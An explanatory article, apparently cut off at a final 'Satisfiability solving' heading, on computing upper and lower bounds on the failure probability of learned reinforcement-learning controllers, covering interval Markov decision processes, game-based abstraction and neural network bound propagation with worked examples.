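# Optimistic and pessimistic safety bounds for learned controllers

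## What it means for a safety estimate to cover every state

A safety bound for a learned controller is an upper or lower limit on the probability that the controller will fail, such as by colliding with something. A pessimistic bound is the upper limit, and an optimistic bound is the lower one. Engineers and computer scientists calculate these bounds for aircraft, car and robot controllers trained by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward. The trained controller is usually a neural network, and reading its weights does not reveal how it will act in an untested situation.

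The usual way to check a controller is to run it many times, in simulation or on the road, and count the failures. Each sampled run is called a rollout. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that such testing alone cannot rule out failures under rare conditions. A bound, by contrast, holds for every state in a specified set, including states that no test visited. Published guarantees differ considerably in which set they cover.

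### The loop between controller and environment

A state is a list of numbers that describes the situation at one instant. For a pole that pivots at one end, the state is its angle and angular velocity. The controller (or policy) is the trained function that maps the state to an action, or to probabilities of actions. The environment maps the state and the action to the next state, which becomes the controller's next input. The full description also includes the set of permitted starting states and the failure set, which contains the states that count as unsafe.

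Chance can enter this loop in several places. In Bacci and Parker's *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), it comes from the hardware, and in their tests each action "sticks" with probability 0.2 and executes twice. Their later paper, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), studies controllers that pick their actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. In Laurenti and Lahijanian's *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023), random noise disturbs every step.

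Checking the network on its own is not enough, because the controller's actions determine which states it meets next. One can take a state with an obstacle straight ahead, allow for some sensor error, and prove that the network never selects "forward" there. Marzari and colleagues call this a step-wise check, and it is the most mature kind. But small errors can compound from one step to the next, so a controller that passes the check at every step may still crash later in the run.

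### The failure probability of a state

Write V(s, k) for the failure probability: the chance that a run starting in state s enters the failure set within k steps. The number k is the horizon. Three rules determine V completely:

- If s is in the failure set, V(s, k) = 1.
- If s is not in the failure set and k = 0, V(s, k) = 0.
- Otherwise V(s, k) = Σ P(s, s′) × V(s′, k − 1), where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′.

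Suppose the pole leans badly and the controller pushes it left. With probability 0.2 the push sticks, and the double push throws the pole past the angle from which it can recover, which counts as failure. With probability 0.8 the push works normally and leaves the pole in a state whose one-step failure probability is 0.1. The two-step failure probability is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. With continuous noise the sum becomes an expected value and nothing else changes. (Laurenti and Lahijanian bound the probability of staying safe, which is 1 − V, so their lower bounds are upper bounds on failure.)

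For a single start and finitely many outcomes per step, the recursion is a finite calculation that a computer can carry out. But the permitted starts form a continuum. Even a narrow range of angles contains infinitely many states, each with its own V, so a computer cannot work through them one at a time. Methods that cover all of them have to group states together and compute bounds on V instead of exact values. Where the horizon is fixed, V(s) is short for V(s, k).

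### A small average and a small worst case

Rollouts estimate an average. The tester repeatedly draws a start from some distribution, runs the controller, and records whether it failed. As the number of runs grows, the fraction of failures approaches the mean of V over that distribution. That mean can be at most p even when V(s) is far above p for some starts s.

For example, a warehouse robot might start anywhere on a floor of 1,000 square metres. From one particular square metre, next to a pillar, its controller always turns into the pillar. From everywhere else it never fails. If starts are spread evenly over the floor, the average failure probability is 0.001. This is a fiftieth of a 0.05 limit, so the robot passes, and about 37% of test campaigns with 1,000 rollouts would record no failure. Yet V is 1 for every start in the bad square metre. More rollouts would only make the estimate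 of the average more precise, and a confidence interval around that estimate is still an interval for the average. If somebody later installs the charging station beside the pillar and the robot starts there every morning, it will crash each time.

The average still limits how common risky starts can be. If the mean of V is 0.001, then at most 0.001 / 0.05 = 2% of starts can have a failure probability above 0.05, which is enough for some purposes. But the 2% applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled from, and it doesn't show where the risky starts are. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) notes that conclusions from simulation depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions represent and cover real operation. The pocket by the pillar is a realistic example, as Marzari and colleagues note that failures in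 reinforcement learning often come from structured regions of states rather than isolated points.

The states with the highest failure bound can occupy a tiny part of the state space. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) analyses networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. Failure means a near mid-air collision, with the two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. For encounters that begin 40 seconds before horizontal separation is lost, the paper proves that the failure probability is below 0.0605 for every combination of altitude difference and vertical speeds in the model's range. The corresponding bound for level flight is 0.0473. The highest bound occurs in a cell of states where the other aircraft is between 656.25 and 664.06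 feet below and descending at 77.34 to 78.13 feet per second, while the pilot's own aircraft descends at 99.22 to 100 feet per second. This cell takes up about one part in 134 million of the full range of those three variables. Neighbouring cells probably have nearly the same risk, so a tester would not need to hit this exact one, but almost all evenly spread rollouts would still fall outside this region.

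### Four meanings of "the whole state space"

In a safety guarantee, "all states" may mean any of four sets, and what a user can rely on depends on which one.

Taken literally, "every state" means any combination of values for the variables. No useful bound on V can hold across all of them, because V equals 1 on the failure set by definition and is close to 1 in states where failure is already unavoidable, such as a car one metre from a wall at motorway speed.

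A more practical set is every state in a bounded operating range. The aircraft model of Katz and colleagues allows altitude differences up to 8,000 feet either way, vertical speeds up to 100 feet per second and up to 40 seconds to go. *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (2021) considers a robot in a closed workspace with obstacles and looks for an upper bound, at every state, on the probability of reaching an unsafe state at horizon k. It calls a state "(p, k)-safe" if that probability is at most p. *Failing with Grace* (2021) offers worst-case bounds "over the whole configuration space" on how far an over-estimate of the states that the controller can reach overlaps with the unsafe ones, which is not a probability.

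Other guarantees cover every permitted starting state. In the cruise-control test of Bacci and Parker's 2022 paper, the car in front drives at a constant 28 metres per second, and the controlled car may start 3 to 10 metres behind it at 26 to 32 metres per second. The guarantee does not cover a car that starts 2 metres behind. *RECREG* (2026) presents a method that overrides a learned controller with a safe backup when the risk grows too high. A theorem in the paper also covers every initial state, guaranteeing that the failure probability from each one is at most a chosen ε. It assumes that the backup controller already meets this limit from every initial state, and that the risks allowed at the individual steps add up to no more than ε.

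The remaining set is every reachable state, meaning any state that a run of the controller can reach from some permitted start. A guarantee about starts takes these states into account, since the recursion for V includes them, but it does not ensure that V is low at each one. A run may begin with a risk of 0.01 and, by bad luck, reach a state where the remaining risk is 0.5. The guarantee does limit how often this happens. A run that reaches a state with remaining risk q or more goes on to fail with probability at least q, so if the start has risk at most p, the chance of ever reaching such a state is at most p / q. In this example the bound is 0.01 / 0.5, or 2%.

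Most published guarantees cover permitted starting states or a bounded operating range, and they often mix the two. The 0.0605 figure for aircraft applies to the starting states of an encounter, 40 seconds before the closest approach. For states a second or two before the closest approach, some bounds from the same analysis are close to 1. Requiring safety across a bounded range can also be too strict. Katz and colleagues object to an earlier worst-case analysis of collision avoidance because some of the states it flagged as unsafe might never occur when aircraft follow the network's advice.

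### Finite and unlimited horizons

Guarantees also differ in how long they last. V(s, k) never decreases as k grows, because a longer run has more chances to fail. The risk over unlimited time is the chance of failing within k steps plus the chance of first failing after step k. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) uses this split to bound the total risk. A finite-horizon guarantee covers only failures within k steps.

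The verified horizon may cover only a small part of a controller's run. If a controller fails with probability 0.001 at each step, its risk is 0.7% over 7 steps and 63% over 1,000. In their 2020 paper, Bacci and Parker trained pendulum and cart-pole controllers on runs of up to 1,000 steps, but their verification reached a horizon of only 7. In their 2022 tests, the horizons ranged from 6 to 20 steps, typically the longest the method could handle in three hours. A short horizon matters less for the aircraft, whose encounter ends after 40 one-second steps, than for a car on a motorway, where 7 steps cover very little of the trip.

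Laurenti and Lahijanian observe that there are two cases over unlimited time. If the safe set contains a region that the system never leaves, the probability of staying safe is the probability of reaching that region without failing first. Otherwise, the system eventually fails with probability 1. Unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise added at every step, makes eventual failure certain, however good the controller is. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025), which itself works with finite horizons, cites a sizeable literature on certificates for the unlimited case.

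### Two bounds and three verdicts

V cannot be computed exactly for a continuum of states, so the analysis bounds it from below and above. "Pessimistic" and "optimistic" refer to how a method treats whatever it has left undetermined. *A Contracting Dynamical System Perspective toward Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) describes the pessimistic calculation as assuming a competitive adversary and the optimistic one as assuming a cooperative agent. For failure, the adversary resolves every open choice to make a crash more likely, and the cooperative agent does the opposite.

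A pessimistic bound U for a set of states means that V(s) ≤ U for every s in the set. An optimistic bound L comes in two strengths. It may be a floor under every state, so that V(s) ≥ L throughout the set, or only a floor under the worst state, which leaves the others free to be safer. The user supplies the safety limit, the largest failure probability that he or she will accept, and comparing it with the bounds gives one of three verdicts:

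- Certified safe: the pessimistic bound is at or below the limit, so every state in the set meets it.
- Shown unsafe: the lower bound on the worst state is above the limit, so at least one state breaks it.
- Undecided: neither comparison settles the matter.

In *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems*, Dutreix and Coogan (2019) similarly sort whole regions of states into "yes", "no" and "undecided". Their "no" is stronger than "shown unsafe" as defined here, because every state in the region must violate the requirement. *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2022) describes how an operator can use such a map to choose acceptable starting conditions, avoid unacceptable ones, and direct further data collection or finer analysis at the rest.

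A pessimistic bound above the safety limit leaves open whether the controller is safe. In the cruise-control test of Bacci and Parker, the pessimistic bound over 7 steps ranged from 0.031 to 0.62, depending on the shapes the analysis used to group states and on how finely it split them. If the limit is 0.05, a bound of 0.031 certifies every permitted start. A bound of 0.62 certifies nothing, but it is not evidence of danger either, since it may be high entirely because the analysis is crude. Only a lower bound can show that a controller is unsafe, and the 2020 paper by the same researchers computed only upper bounds and left lower ones to future work. Its coloured maps of risk across the pendulum's starting states can therefore show where the controller is safe, but not where it is unsafe.

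### A robot and a corridor

The calculations that follow use one small example. A robot starts somewhere in region A. At its first step it enters a narrow corridor, region B, with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 that depends on its exact starting state. Otherwise it finishes safely. Once in the corridor, it collides with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2 that depends on its exact state there. Otherwise it finishes safely. The safety limit for starts in A is 0.05.

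Each exact state has one definite failure probability. The analysis gives a range only because it treats all the states in a region as one. Every state in the corridor has a failure probability at or above the limit, but the robot does not start there. The task is to decide whether V(s) ≤ 0.05 for every s in A, and the four figures do not determine whether the starting states most likely to lead into the corridor also lead to its most dangerous states.

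## Computing an upper and a lower bound on failure for a group of states

If a computer can list every reachable state, and each step has finitely many outcomes, it can solve the recursion for V directly. This gives the exact failure probability, so the pessimistic and optimistic bounds are equal.

### Exact answers for finite systems

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compute exact probabilities for controllers that pick their actions at random. Their program begins at the initial state and gets the network's action probabilities there. It then adds every state that an action with nonzero probability can lead to, and repeats both steps for each new state until it finds no more. To get the probability of moving from s to s′, it multiplies the probability that the controller picks each action by the probability that the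 action leads to s′, and adds up the products. In their example, the controller picks "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads from A to B with probability 0.2, so the move from A to B has probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

The result is a Markov chain, a list of states with a fixed probability for each move between them. A model checker, a program that computes the probabilities of events in such models, then finds V. Rounding and early stopping can make its answer slightly inexact, which a later section discusses. The size of the neural network hardly matters, because the program only queries the network, without analysing its weights.

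The result can depend on whether the program follows unlikely actions too. In one test, based on the video game Crazy Climber, the controller climbs a wall and has to avoid falling objects. The full chain had 40,960 states and gave a collision probability of 1 over unlimited time. A faster method that follows only the most probable action in each state built 8,192 states and gave a collision probability of 0. Presumably the controller seldom picks the dangerous actions, but over unlimited time it eventually does.

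Another test had a robot and two moving obstacles on a grid. The chain had 15,625 states and 892,165 transitions, took 22 minutes to build and check, and gave a 0.84 probability of collision within 100 steps. Gross and Spieker also checked this environment without the controller, by allowing every action and taking the worst one at each step. That took two seconds and gave a probability of 1, which is a correct upper bound for any controller but gives no information about the trained one.

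The method needs a controller without memory, discrete states and actions, and a manageable number of states. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) describes an electric taxi that has to deliver a passenger before its battery runs out. The taxi model has 93 states on a 3 × 3 grid, about 8,200 on a 10 × 10 grid, and about 10 million on a 100 × 100 grid.

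### Grouping states into regions

For larger models, and for continuous states, the analysis has to group states into regions. The states in a region differ in their transition probabilities, so the model needs a way to represent them together. Averaging the probabilities is unsafe because the result can be too low or too high, with no indication of which. Schmidt and colleagues give a small model in which the highest achievable probability of reaching a target is 0.6. Averaging over a group of two states gives 0.5, and averaging over a group of three gives 1.

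An abstraction keeps the full range instead. It is a finite model over regions that includes every behaviour of the real system, and possibly more. Bacci and Parker, in their 2022 paper, build one from two ingredients:

- For each region and action, a successor region that contains the next state of every state in the original region.
- For each region and action, an interval that contains the probability with which the controller picks that action, at every state in the region. (The next section explains how to compute these intervals for a neural network.)

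The successor region is usually bigger than the exact set of next states, because that set can have an awkward shape and the method encloses it in a simpler one, such as a box.

If continuous noise disturbs every step, a single action can lead from one state to many regions. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (Riccardi, Badings and colleagues, 2026) divides the whole state space into regions and assigns a probability interval to each move from a region R to a region R′. The interval runs from the smallest to the largest probability of landing in R′ over all states in R.

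Both constructions produce an interval Markov decision process (IMDP), which has a finite set of regions, one or more choices in each region, and an interval for the probability of moving to each successor region under each choice. Bacci and Parker's version splits a region R into pieces R₁, R₂ and so on, in each of which the controller behaves similarly, and choice j means that the true state lies in piece j. The choice is open only because the analysis does not track which piece the robot is in, and the robot does not make it.

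To get a single failure probability from an IMDP, one has to choose, at every step, a piece and a set of probabilities that lie within the intervals and sum to 1. The probabilities may differ from one visit to the next. Riccardi and colleagues mention another reading of an IMDP, in which the probabilities stay fixed for the whole run, and note that both readings give the same worst-case values for the unlimited-time problems they study. For a fixed number of steps, a bound on a real system needs the reading that lets the probabilities change, because a robot that passes through the same region twice will probably be at a different exact state each time.

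### The two recursions

Write U(R, k) for the pessimistic value of region R over k steps and L(R, k) for the optimistic one. The pessimistic value settles every unknown in favour of failure:

- If any state in R is in the failure set, U(R, k) = 1.
- If no state in R is in the failure set and k = 0, U(R, k) = 0.
- Otherwise U(R, k) is the maximum of Σ p(R′) × U(R′, k − 1), over all pieces of R and all permitted probabilities p. The sum runs over the successor regions R′.

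The optimistic value settles every unknown against failure:

- If all states in R are in the failure set, L(R, k) = 1.
- If some state in R is outside the failure set and k = 0, L(R, k) = 0.
- Otherwise L(R, k) is the minimum of Σ p(R′) × L(R′, k − 1), over the same pieces and probabilities.

These have the same form as the recursion for V, with regions in place of states. Bacci and Parker call the pessimistic value "max-max", because it maximises over the pieces and again over the probabilities. By the same convention the optimistic value would be "min-min".

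The intervals allow infinitely many choices of probabilities, but a simple rule finds the worst one. Suppose a piece has three successor regions with pessimistic values 1, 0.5 and 0, and the intervals for reaching them are [0.1, 0.4], [0.2, 0.5] and [0.3, 0.6]. The rule first gives each successor its lower limit, which leaves 0.4 of the probability to assign. It then adds as much as possible to the most dangerous successor, which rises from 0.1 to its limit of 0.4. The remaining 0.1 goes to the next most dangerous successor, which rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The piece's pessimistic value is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.55.

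For the optimistic value, the spare probability goes to the safest successor first. If the three optimistic values were also 1, 0.5 and 0, the result would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.25. Schmidt and colleagues use this rule in their proofs. Applying the rule takes little more than sorting a list, and Bacci and Parker report that they spent most of their computing time building the IMDP rather than solving it.

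### Why the bounds are sound

Bacci and Parker prove by induction on k that V(s, k) ≤ U(R, k) for every region R, every state s in R and every number of steps k (Theorem 1).

We start with k = 0. If s is in the failure set, then R contains a failing state, so V(s, 0) and U(R, 0) are both 1. If s is not in the failure set, then V(s, 0) = 0, and U(R, 0) is at least 0.

Now suppose that the claim holds for k − 1 steps. If R contains a failing state, U(R, k) = 1 and there is nothing left to prove. Otherwise s has not failed, and it lies in one of the pieces of R, say piece j. Write π(a) for the probability that the controller picks action a in state s, s_a for the state that this action leads to, and R_a for the successor region of piece j under the same action. Then

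V(s, k) = Σ π(a) × V(s_a, k − 1) ≤ Σ π(a) × U(R_a, k − 1) ≤ U(R, k),

where the sums run over the actions. The first inequality holds because s_a lies in R_a, so the claim for k − 1 steps applies to it. The second holds because piece j, together with the probabilities π(a), is one of the options over which U takes its maximum. These probabilities lie within the intervals, and they sum to 1.

At this last step, the proof printed in the paper uses the upper end of every interval instead of the controller's true probabilities. The upper ends can sum to more than 1, as in the example above (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.5), and then they are not a permitted option. Using the true probabilities π(a) fixes the proof, so the theorem still holds.

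The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that L(R, k) ≤ V(s, k). If s is in the failure set, V(s, k) = 1, which no value of L exceeds. Otherwise, its true behaviour is one of the options L minimises over. The optimistic value therefore bounds every state in the region from below, which is the stronger of the two kinds of lower bound.

These proofs hold however large the regions are and however loosely the successor regions fit. With a cruder abstraction, the maximum and minimum are taken over more options, so U rises and L falls, but both remain valid bounds. However, if a successor region misses even one possible next state, the first inequality can fail, and the bound may be false for some starting states.

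### Regions that are partly unsafe

The two recursions label failing regions differently, and mixing up the labels makes the bounds wrong. Suppose the edge of a pillar runs through a region, so some of its states are collisions and others are safe. For the pessimistic bound, the whole region has to count as failed, because otherwise U could be 0 in a region that contains a collision. For the optimistic bound, it must not count as failed, because L = 1 would mean that every state in the region is certain to fail, including the safe ones beside the pillar.

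Bacci and Parker label a region as failing if any of its states fails, which is right for their upper bound. But just replacing each maximum with a minimum in their IMDP could give a false lower bound. A region that only touches the pillar would still have the value 1, so the labels have to change along with the recursion.

Drawing the regions so that each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, as Riccardi and colleagues assume, avoids the issue. They point out that this may be impossible. For instance, no finite number of flat-sided regions fits a circle exactly, so a round pillar always leaves some mixed regions at its edge. Their remedy is to over- or under-approximate the labels, which weakens the bounds.

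### Solving the robot example

In the robot example, the probability of moving from region A into corridor B is between 0.1 and 0.3, and the probability of colliding in B is between 0.05 and 0.2. The IMDP has four regions: A, B, "collided" and "finished". The horizon is two steps, and each region offers a single choice, so only the probabilities are undetermined.

The calculation works backwards from the end of the run. For a robot in the corridor with one step to go, the pessimistic value is 0.2 and the optimistic value is 0.05. For a robot in A with two steps to go,

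U(A, 2) = 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and L(A, 2) = 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005.

Every starting state in A therefore has a failure probability between 0.005 and 0.06. The safety limit of 0.05 lies between these bounds, so the verdict is "undecided".

Robots with different failure probabilities can fit these figures. One robot enters the corridor with probability 0.3 from some starts, always at a spot where the collision probability is 0.1, and with probability 0.1 from others, always at a spot where it is 0.2. Its failure probabilities from these starts are 0.03 and 0.02, so the controller meets the limit if no other start is riskier. Another robot has a start from which it enters with probability 0.3 and arrives at the most dangerous spot, so its failure probability from that start is 0.06. The IMDP is the same for both robots because it records how likely the robot is to enter the corridor but not where in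 the corridor it arrives. Splitting the corridor into smaller regions would recover some of that information, as the section on refinement discusses.

### Why "max-min" need not be a lower bound

Model checkers can also compute a max-min value for an IMDP, choosing the pieces to make failure more likely and the probabilities to make it less likely. Bacci and Parker warn that this value is "not necessarily" a lower bound on the failure probability, although it looks like one for the worst state because it combines the worst piece with favorable probabilities. They still suggest using it to guide refinement.

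A system with no randomness shows why. A cart starts at a position x between 0 and 1 on a track, and its first step takes it to 2 + x/2, which is between 2 and 2.5. After that, a cart at 2.5 or below stays where it is, and a cart above 2.5 would roll off the end of the track, which counts as failure. No permitted start leads to failure, so V = 0 for all of them.

Suppose the analysis encloses the landing positions in a region from 2 to 3 and splits it at 2.5. The upper piece is unsafe, but no cart ever reaches it. The IMDP records only that the cart is somewhere in the region, so maximizing over the pieces selects the upper one. Every transition has probability exactly 1, so minimizing over transition probabilities changes nothing. The max-min failure probability is therefore 1, even though the system never fails.

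A tighter enclosure would fix that example, but max-min can be wrong even if every region fits exactly. Suppose a fair coin sends the cart to track C or track D, and the cart keeps its position x. At the next step, the cart crashes on track C if x is below 0.5 and on track D if x is 0.5 or above. From any starting position, the cart crashes on exactly one track, so V = 0.5 everywhere. Max-min picks the crashing piece on each track and again gives 1, although no single starting position leads to both pieces.

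Every piece of the starting region contains permitted starts, so the largest optimistic value among those pieces is a valid lower bound on failure from the worst start. This bound can be higher than the smallest optimistic value among them. After the first step, however, the lower bound must be calculated using whichever piece makes failure least likely.

Confusingly, max-min is a valid lower bound in some other papers, because the choices in their IMDPs stand for something else. In the taxi model of Schmidt and colleagues, the choices are real actions, such as driving left or right, and all the uncertainty from grouping sits in the intervals. Max-min then gives a true lower bound on the highest probability that any sequence of actions can achieve. If the controller is already fixed, as it is in a theorem by Riccardi and colleagues, each region has just one choice, and the minimum and maximum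 over the intervals lie on either side of the true probability. (Their theorem concerns the probability of meeting a specification, so the two bounds swap places for failure.)

### Environments with choices of their own

The optimistic recursion always gives a valid lower bound, but the bound can be very weak. In the coin example, the recursion picks the safe piece on both tracks and returns 0, although the true value is 0.5. The bound is weaker still when the environment can make choices whose probabilities are unknown, such as another driver braking or accelerating. The failure probability of a state s then depends on those choices. Vmax(s) denotes the highest failure probability they can produce, and Vmin(s) the lowest.

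For safety, Vmax is usually the figure of interest. An ordinary abstraction combines the other driver's choices with the choices created by grouping states. As *MeGARA* (Braitling, Ferrer Fioriti and colleagues, 2014) summarises, this gives an upper bound on Vmax and a lower bound on Vmin. The lower bound on Vmin is also a lower bound on Vmax, but a poor one, because it assumes that the other driver is as helpful as possible.

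*Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker) proposed treating the abstraction as a two-player game to keep the two kinds of choice separate. *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2010) developed the idea further. In this game, one player picks an exact state in the current region, and the other picks one of the options available to the environment in that state. The next region is then drawn at random, and the game continues. Each player can try to raise or lower the failure probability, and the four combinations give four bounds.

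Suppose the corridor contains another vehicle and a region consists of two states, s and t. In state s, the robot's failure probability is 0.1 if the vehicle stops and 0.4 if it keeps moving. In state t, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.3.

| Bound for every state in the region | Player who picks the state | Player who picks the vehicle's action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on Vmin | lowers the risk | lowers the risk | 0.1 |
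| Upper bound on Vmin | raises the risk | lowers the risk | 0.2 |
| Lower bound on Vmax | lowers the risk | raises the risk | 0.3 |
| Upper bound on Vmax | raises the risk | raises the risk | 0.4 |

An abstraction that merged the two kinds of choice would give only the range from 0.1 to 0.4, which is too wide to determine whether the robot meets a safety limit of 0.25. The game gives a lower bound of 0.3 on Vmax in both states, so if the vehicle behaves badly, the robot exceeds the limit wherever it is in the region.

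Kattenbelt and colleagues prove that the four bounds hold however the states are grouped. In one of their small examples, the true minimum probability of reaching a target is 0.15. The game gives bounds of 0 and 0.5, while the merged abstraction gives 0 and 1. The recursion is much as before. It takes a maximum or minimum at each player's turn and a weighted average over random outcomes.

The game can also be far smaller than the original system, because it merges exact states whose options look the same at the level of regions. The largest model of Zeroconf, a protocol that lets a new device pick its own network address, had 838,905 states, while its game had 881 regions. The longest expected time to finish, over all the choices in the model, was 8.23, and the game bounded it between 8.12 and 8.30. However, the prototype built the full model before shrinking it, so this result does not extend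 the method to systems too large to list.

If the environment has no choices of its own, Vmin and Vmax are the same, and the four bounds reduce to one lower and one upper bound. A game can still give tighter bounds than an IMDP. Suppose a region has two states. From one, the robot hits the left pillar with probability 0.2 and otherwise takes the left exit. From the other, it hits the right pillar with probability 0.2 and otherwise takes the right exit. Both states have a failure probability of 0.2. An IMDP with a single choice for this region, and a separate region for each pillar and exit, has the interval [0, 0.2] for each pillar and [0, 0.8] for each exit. Its pessimistic value is 0.4, because both pillars can have probability 0.2 at once, and its optimistic value is 0, because both can have probability 0. The game keeps each state's probabilities together, so both of its bounds are 0.2.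 In the experiments of Schmidt and colleagues, games mostly gave narrower bounds than IMDPs, and the two bounds often coincided.

This advantage is hard to use with the controllers that Bacci and Parker study. The action probabilities that a neural network outputs can differ slightly at every state, so a game would need infinitely many options in each region. Intervals summarise these probabilities with two numbers per action, a lower and an upper bound.

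*Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* (Esparza and Gaiser, 2011) extends the game approach to regions that may overlap, as enlarged successor regions often do. Its game also covers regions in which only some states are targets. One player can propose to end the run as having reached the target, and the other may refuse unless every state in the region is a target.

They test the approach on a program that receives up to 100 packets over a connection that breaks with probability 0.01 at each packet. If it breaks before the first packet arrives, the environment decides whether the program fails or starts again. The highest failure probability is 0.01, which occurs if the environment always chooses failure. Their first abstraction enlarged the regions early to keep the model small, and it gave an exact lower bound of 0.01 but a trivial upper bound of 1. When they delayed the enlargement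 until the program's loop had run a second time, the upper bound fell to 0.01 as well.

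## Bounding what a neural network can do across a region

The IMDP from the previous section needs an interval for the probability of each action in each region. Running the network gives the action probabilities for only one state at a time, so the methods in this section analyse the whole region at once.

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by trained weights, adds them up and adds a constant. Neurons in the hidden layers then apply an activation function, usually ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with 0. If the controller chooses among several actions, the last layer produces one number, called a logit, for each action. Some controllers pick the action with the highest logit, so the analysis must find which actions can have the highest logit somewhere in the region. Bacci and Parker's controllers turn the logits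 into probabilities, so the analysis must find how high and how low each probability can be in the region. If the output is itself the action, such as a steering angle, the analysis must find its range.

Testing a network only at the ends of an input range does not bound its outputs in between. The small network ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 1) outputs 0 at both x = 0 and x = 2, but 1 at x = 1. A sound method returns an output range that contains every value the network can output in the region, and an exact method returns the smallest such range.

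### Interval propagation

The running example is y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2. Up to x = 1, the second term is 0, so y = x. For larger x, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The true range of y is therefore [0, 1].

Interval propagation starts with a range for each input and works through the network layer by layer, recording only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. To get the upper limit of a weighted sum, it uses the upper limits of the values with positive weights and the lower limits of those with negative weights. The final range for each output contains every value the network can produce from those inputs, but is usually wider than necessary. The method takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once.

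In the example, ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2] and ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 1]. Subtracting these intervals gives [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2], which is three times as wide as the true range. The result is too wide because the method doesn't account for both terms depending on the same x. The upper limit of 2, for example, would require x to be 2 in the first term and at most 1 in the second.

Splitting the input at x = 1 helps with one end of the range:

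- For x in [0, 1], the second term is 0, so the method gives [0, 1], which is exact.
- For x in [1, 2], the first term lies in [1, 2] and the second in [0, 1], so the method gives [0, 2], although y is always 1.

Together the two halves give the interval [0, 2]. The lower limit is now correct, but the upper limit hasn't changed. Cutting [1, 2] into n equal pieces lowers the upper limit to 1 + 1/n, so it takes 100 pieces to get within 0.01 of the true maximum of 1. With several inputs, the total number of pieces is the product of the number used for each input.

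### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation takes the same inputs but bounds each neuron between two linear functions of the input instead of two numbers, so the bounds reflect how the neuron depends on the input.

If the sum z entering a ReLU lies between l and u, there are three cases. When l ≥ 0, the ReLU outputs z, and when u ≤ 0, it outputs 0, so a straight line describes it exactly. Otherwise the ReLU bends at 0, inside the range. The line u × (z − l) / (u − l) joins the two ends of the graph and lies on or above it. Any line α × z with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the graph.

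In the example, x is never negative, so ReLU(x) = x. For the second ReLU, z = x − 1 runs from −1 to 1. Its upper line is (z + 1) / 2 = x / 2, and its lower line is α × (x − 1). Because y subtracts this ReLU, its upper line gives the lower bound on y, and its lower line gives the upper bound:

x − x / 2 ≤ y ≤ x − α × (x − 1).

The left side is x / 2, which is never below 0. The right side is largest at x = 2, where it equals 2 − α. Setting the slope α to 0 gives an upper limit of 2, which is no better than interval propagation. Setting it to 1 gives the exact limit of 1. Any slope between 0 and 1 is also sound, so a poor choice in that range only loosens the bound.

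In a deeper network, the method works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines until only the inputs remain. This leaves a linear function of the inputs, whose maximum over a box is easy to find because each input goes to one end of its range. The best-known version is CROWN, which sets the slopes by a fixed rule. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, their report on an annual contest for these tools, that CROWN's successor, α-CROWN, searches for better slopes by gradient ascent.

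Even with the best slopes, linear relaxation can give bounds wider than the true range. For y = ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(x − 1) on the same inputs, the true range is [0, 0.5], but the tightest bounds from linear relaxation are [−0.25, 0.75] because both ReLUs now bend inside their input ranges.

### Mixed-integer programming

A ReLU has only two modes, on and off, and one can describe it exactly with a variable d that must be 0 or 1. In the "big-M" encoding that Bacci and Parker use, a neuron with incoming sum a and output z satisfies

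0 ≤ z − a ≤ M × d and 0 ≤ z ≤ M × (1 − d),

where M is a constant at least as large as any value that a or z can take, ignoring signs. If d = 0, then z = a, which is possible only if a is at least 0. If d = 1, then z = 0, which is possible only if a is at most 0.

The solver takes these constraints for every neuron, a region with flat sides, and a quantity to maximise or minimise, such as one logit. It returns the exact maximum or minimum, apart from rounding. In the running example, d = 0 for the second ReLU means x ≥ 1 and y = 1, and d = 1 means x ≤ 1 and y = x. The solver finds a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.

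M has to be large enough that the constraints don't exclude valid inputs. With M = 0.5 for the second ReLU, the constraints for d = 1 require 1 − x ≤ 0.5, which rules out every x below 0.5. The solver would report a range of [0.5, 1], even though y is 0 at x = 0. Interval propagation can find a safe M with little computation.

Bacci and Parker solve two of these problems for each action, one for each end of the logit's range. Their most precise cruise-control analysis, which gave the bound of 0.031 mentioned earlier, produced 7,609 polyhedra (regions with flat sides). With two actions, there are four problems per polyhedron, or roughly 30,000 in total if each polyhedron needs its own. The analysis took two and a half hours, although the network had only two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

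### Satisfiability solving

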